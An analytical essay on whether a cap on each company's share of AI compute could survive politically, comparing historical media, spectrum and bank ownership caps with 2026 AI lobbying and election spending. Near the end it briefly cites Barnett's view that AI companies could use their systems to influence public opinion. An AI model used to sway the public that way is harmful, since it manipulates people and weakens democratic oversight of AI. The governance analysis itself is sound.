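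The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a looser cap earns one company an extra $1 billion a year and costs each of 130 million households $10. The households together lose $1.3 billion, more than the company gains. But no household would sensibly spend more than $10 to prevent the change, while the company could spend hundreds of millions and still profit.

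Sam Peltzman developed the idea into a model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). A politician sets an industry's price $p$ to win as much political support $M$ as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit $\pi$ and falls as customers pay more. At the best price for the politician,

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi}{dp} = -\frac{\partial M}{\partial p}$$

The left side is the support that a slightly higher price would win from the industry, and the right side is the support it would lose among customers. Because a higher price always loses some customer support, the politician sets the price below the level that would earn the industry the most.

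If the politician sets the level of a cap instead of a price, the same reasoning predicts a compromise, such as the 39% that Congress chose in 2004. It also predicts a stricter cap when voters care more about the issue.

### How long caps have held large firms

Large owners had usually reached the television limit before it rose, but they sometimes waited a long time:

| Limit | When a leading firm reached it | When the limit gave way | Wait |
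|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven television stations, at most five of them VHF** | By the late 1950s | 1984 | About 25 years |
| **35% of television households** | 2000, when Viacom bought CBS | 2004 | 4 years |
| **39% of television households** | 2019, when Nexstar bought Tribune | 2026, by waiver | 7 years |
| **10% of national deposits** | 2007 | Not yet | 19 years so far |

ABC, CBS and NBC each owned five VHF stations for most of the thirty years that the seven-station limit was in force. They were three of the most influential companies in the country, but the limit did not change. Only the 35% limit lasted five years or less.

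The spectrum cap applied market by market, so it has no single date to compare. When it ended, carriers were at the limit in only a few of the markets the FCC had checked.

State deposit caps offer more cases. In 1998, American Banker reported that 48 states had one. Thirty-four had kept the standard 30%, and only Michigan and Utah had abolished their caps. Norwest, a large Midwestern bank, had already run into the limits in Iowa and other farm states, and its lobbyist called such laws outdated. The Bankers Roundtable, which represented the 125 biggest banks, wanted to rely on antitrust law alone. By the end of 2005, only four states had no cap, up from two. Others may have raised theirs without dropping them, but the caps weakened slowly given that a well-organised industry disliked them.

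### Who defends a cap

Stigler's reasoning explains part of this. Small banks had a lot to lose from giant competitors, and they were as well organised as the big ones. Jim Leach, who chaired the House Banking Committee in 1998, promised to oppose any increase in the national limit.

In television, cable companies have a similar stake because they expect larger station owners to charge them more. TV Technology's *Pay-TV Operators Ask FCC to Pause TV Station Ownership Cap Rules* reports the cable associations' complaint that the FCC left this problem to its reviews of individual mergers, after staff reviewing individual deals had said for months that it belonged in an industry-wide proceeding. If that account is right, the cable companies could not get the problem addressed in either place, which may be one reason they prefer a fixed limit.

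The unions that Butts lists as suing over the repeal represent writers and journalists. Their members work for the companies that would merge, so they too have more at stake than the average viewer.

But these defenders can change sides. The National Association of Broadcasters was the strongest supporter of the 35% limit in 2003, when its members feared the networks. By 2026 it was pressing for repeal. Many of the local station groups it represents had by then grown large enough for the cap to restrict them.

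A compute cap would need defenders of this kind. They might include developers that rent their chips, and smaller cloud companies, since customers would have to buy from them the capacity that Google and Microsoft could not add. Nobody has yet had a reason to organise around such a rule, so it is hard to predict how strong its defenders would be.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies would certainly reach a cap quickly. Four were already over 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and a leading owner could outgrow a fixed limit within a year. They are also spending much more on lobbying than they used to. The table shows what three of them reported spending on the federal government in 2026:

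| Company | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | $3.89 million | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| **Anthropic** | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| **OpenAI** | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

The third-quarter figures and Nvidia's total come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and $6 million in 2025. The other first-half figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled in a year, and OpenAI's nearly doubled.

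Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined lobbying spending for the third quarter at about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting methods.

The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, both roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

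These sums are a poor guide to what the companies would spend to fight a cap that threatened their growth. At its first-half rate, Google would spend $13 million on lobbying in a year. Its parent, Alphabet, plans to spend about $200 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, or $13 million about every 34 minutes.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).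 A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million in spending on House and Senate races. NDTV Profit's higher combined total probably includes state races and other costs.

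Wealthy individuals gave more than either network spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that over the election cycle Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mostly to Republicans. These totals overlap with the networks' totals. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, spent over $445 million, though he has many interests besides AI.

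### What the money bought

The AI networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two sides in that primary by late October. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million.

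After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. One exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races undecided at the time of the count, but many of them ran in safe seats. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

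Winning candidates did not always support their backers' agenda either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The cryptocurrency industry had done better in 2024 with a similar strategy. It helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had proposed strict limits on the size of banks. In newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026), Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, explains the difference by saying that most people rarely encounter cryptocurrency, but they see AI all around them and worry about their jobs and electricity bills. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 after campaigning on unease about data centres.

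This fits Peltzman's model, in which an industry gets less of what it wants when voters pay attention, and it weakens the argument that AI companies could buy a higher cap. Voters pay attention to data centres near their homes, but few would follow a dispute about whether to count a chip at its 16-bit or 4-bit speed. The UHF discount survived for decades in similar obscurity. If a compute cap lost its force, the cause would more likely be counting rules, exceptions and waivers than an open vote to raise it.

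The companies' money is also more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. NDTV Profit explains that a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Those obstacles make a statutory cap hard to enact, but they would also protect it from repeal.

### How much three caps can show

Officials have loosened or ended two of the three caps. Even if the three were a random sample of all ownership caps, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share loosened or ended would run from about 9% to 99%. But they are not a random sample, since all three are American, the FCC wrote two of them, and most of the loosening happened after 1980, when American officials of both parties generally favoured deregulation. Britain and India raised their spectrum limits but kept them.

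None of the three caps was meant to prevent a catastrophe, either. People may defend a cap more firmly if they believe it keeps a company from seizing power or building something that could kill them. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% did not, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. That suggests many people would accept real sacrifices for safety, though the question was about development, not who owns the chips.

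Fear of catastrophe may not help an ownership cap for long, because people who fear a dangerous model have more reason to defend a limit on training than a limit on ownership. Success could also undermine the cap, because if no company abused its power, owners would argue that the limit had never been necessary, much as the FCC in 2001 treated healthy competition as a reason to end the spectrum cap.

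A few companies supply most AI chips, which would make a compute cap easier to enforce but would not stop politicians from raising it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the smallest circuits. The market shares are a few years old, and Google's own chips now make up a large part of the total, but a regulator could still learn about most new chips from a handful of suppliers. Bank regulators had no comparable group of firms that could tell them where every new deposit went.

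### How compute differs from the older resources

In other respects compute is a harder resource to cap:

| | Deposits | Television | Spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission to hold it in the United States** | Bank charter, plus approval of each merger | Licence for each station | Licence for each block | None |
| **Average growth of the total** | About 5% a year since 2007 | About 1% a year (households) | About 6% a year since 1996 | About 230% a year since 2022 |
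| **Can a company serve Americans from abroad?** | Only to a small extent | Hardly at all | No | Yes, for many uses |

The agency that enforced a compute cap would have to build a chip registry from scratch. It would be vulnerable in its first years, when it had little data and few allies, and a company could challenge the registration requirement and the cap separately.

Rivalry with other countries would give the companies an argument that television owners never had. Barnett's *The Closing Window*, on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a state that slows its own development risks falling behind its rivals. A cap on each company's share need not reduce the national total if other American companies build what the cap stops Google from building. But they might not build it in time, so officials worried about China would be tempted to grant waivers. Chinese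 companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the United States has room for some shortfall, though politicians may disagree.

Rapid growth would make a fixed quantity cap tighter each year, but better algorithms would let companies do more with the chips they were permitted. The highest estimate Barnett cites is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls 60-fold each year. At that rate, after about 20 months a company could do with its permitted chips what once took a thousand times as many. The cap could therefore stay unchanged in law and seem stricter to companies each year, even as it limited their systems' abilities less.

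### The cost of delay

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away a government's ability to restrain AI. He judges four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. Progress in algorithms is in the last group, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse, and so is society's dependence on AI.

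Barnett counts the political influence of AI companies among the reversible developments, but *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* warns that waiting gives the companies time to entrench their power and makes weak regulation more likely. The 2026 elections lend Barnett some support, because a public backlash overcame a lot of money within a year. But he expects the companies' power to grow, and suggests that they could use their systems to influence public opinion.

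Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of these developments. A government might realize only afterward that it had waited too long, so he advises acting early. The measures he proposes, such as locating existing chips and requiring new ones to report where they are, would cost relatively little today. He wants to keep open the option of stopping dangerous training and does not discuss limits on one company's share. But a regulator would need a record of who has the chips to calculate any company's share, and every year of unrecorded sales would make that record harder to assemble.

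Another of his recommendations would work against an ownership cap. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make inspection easier but also increase the largest owners' share.
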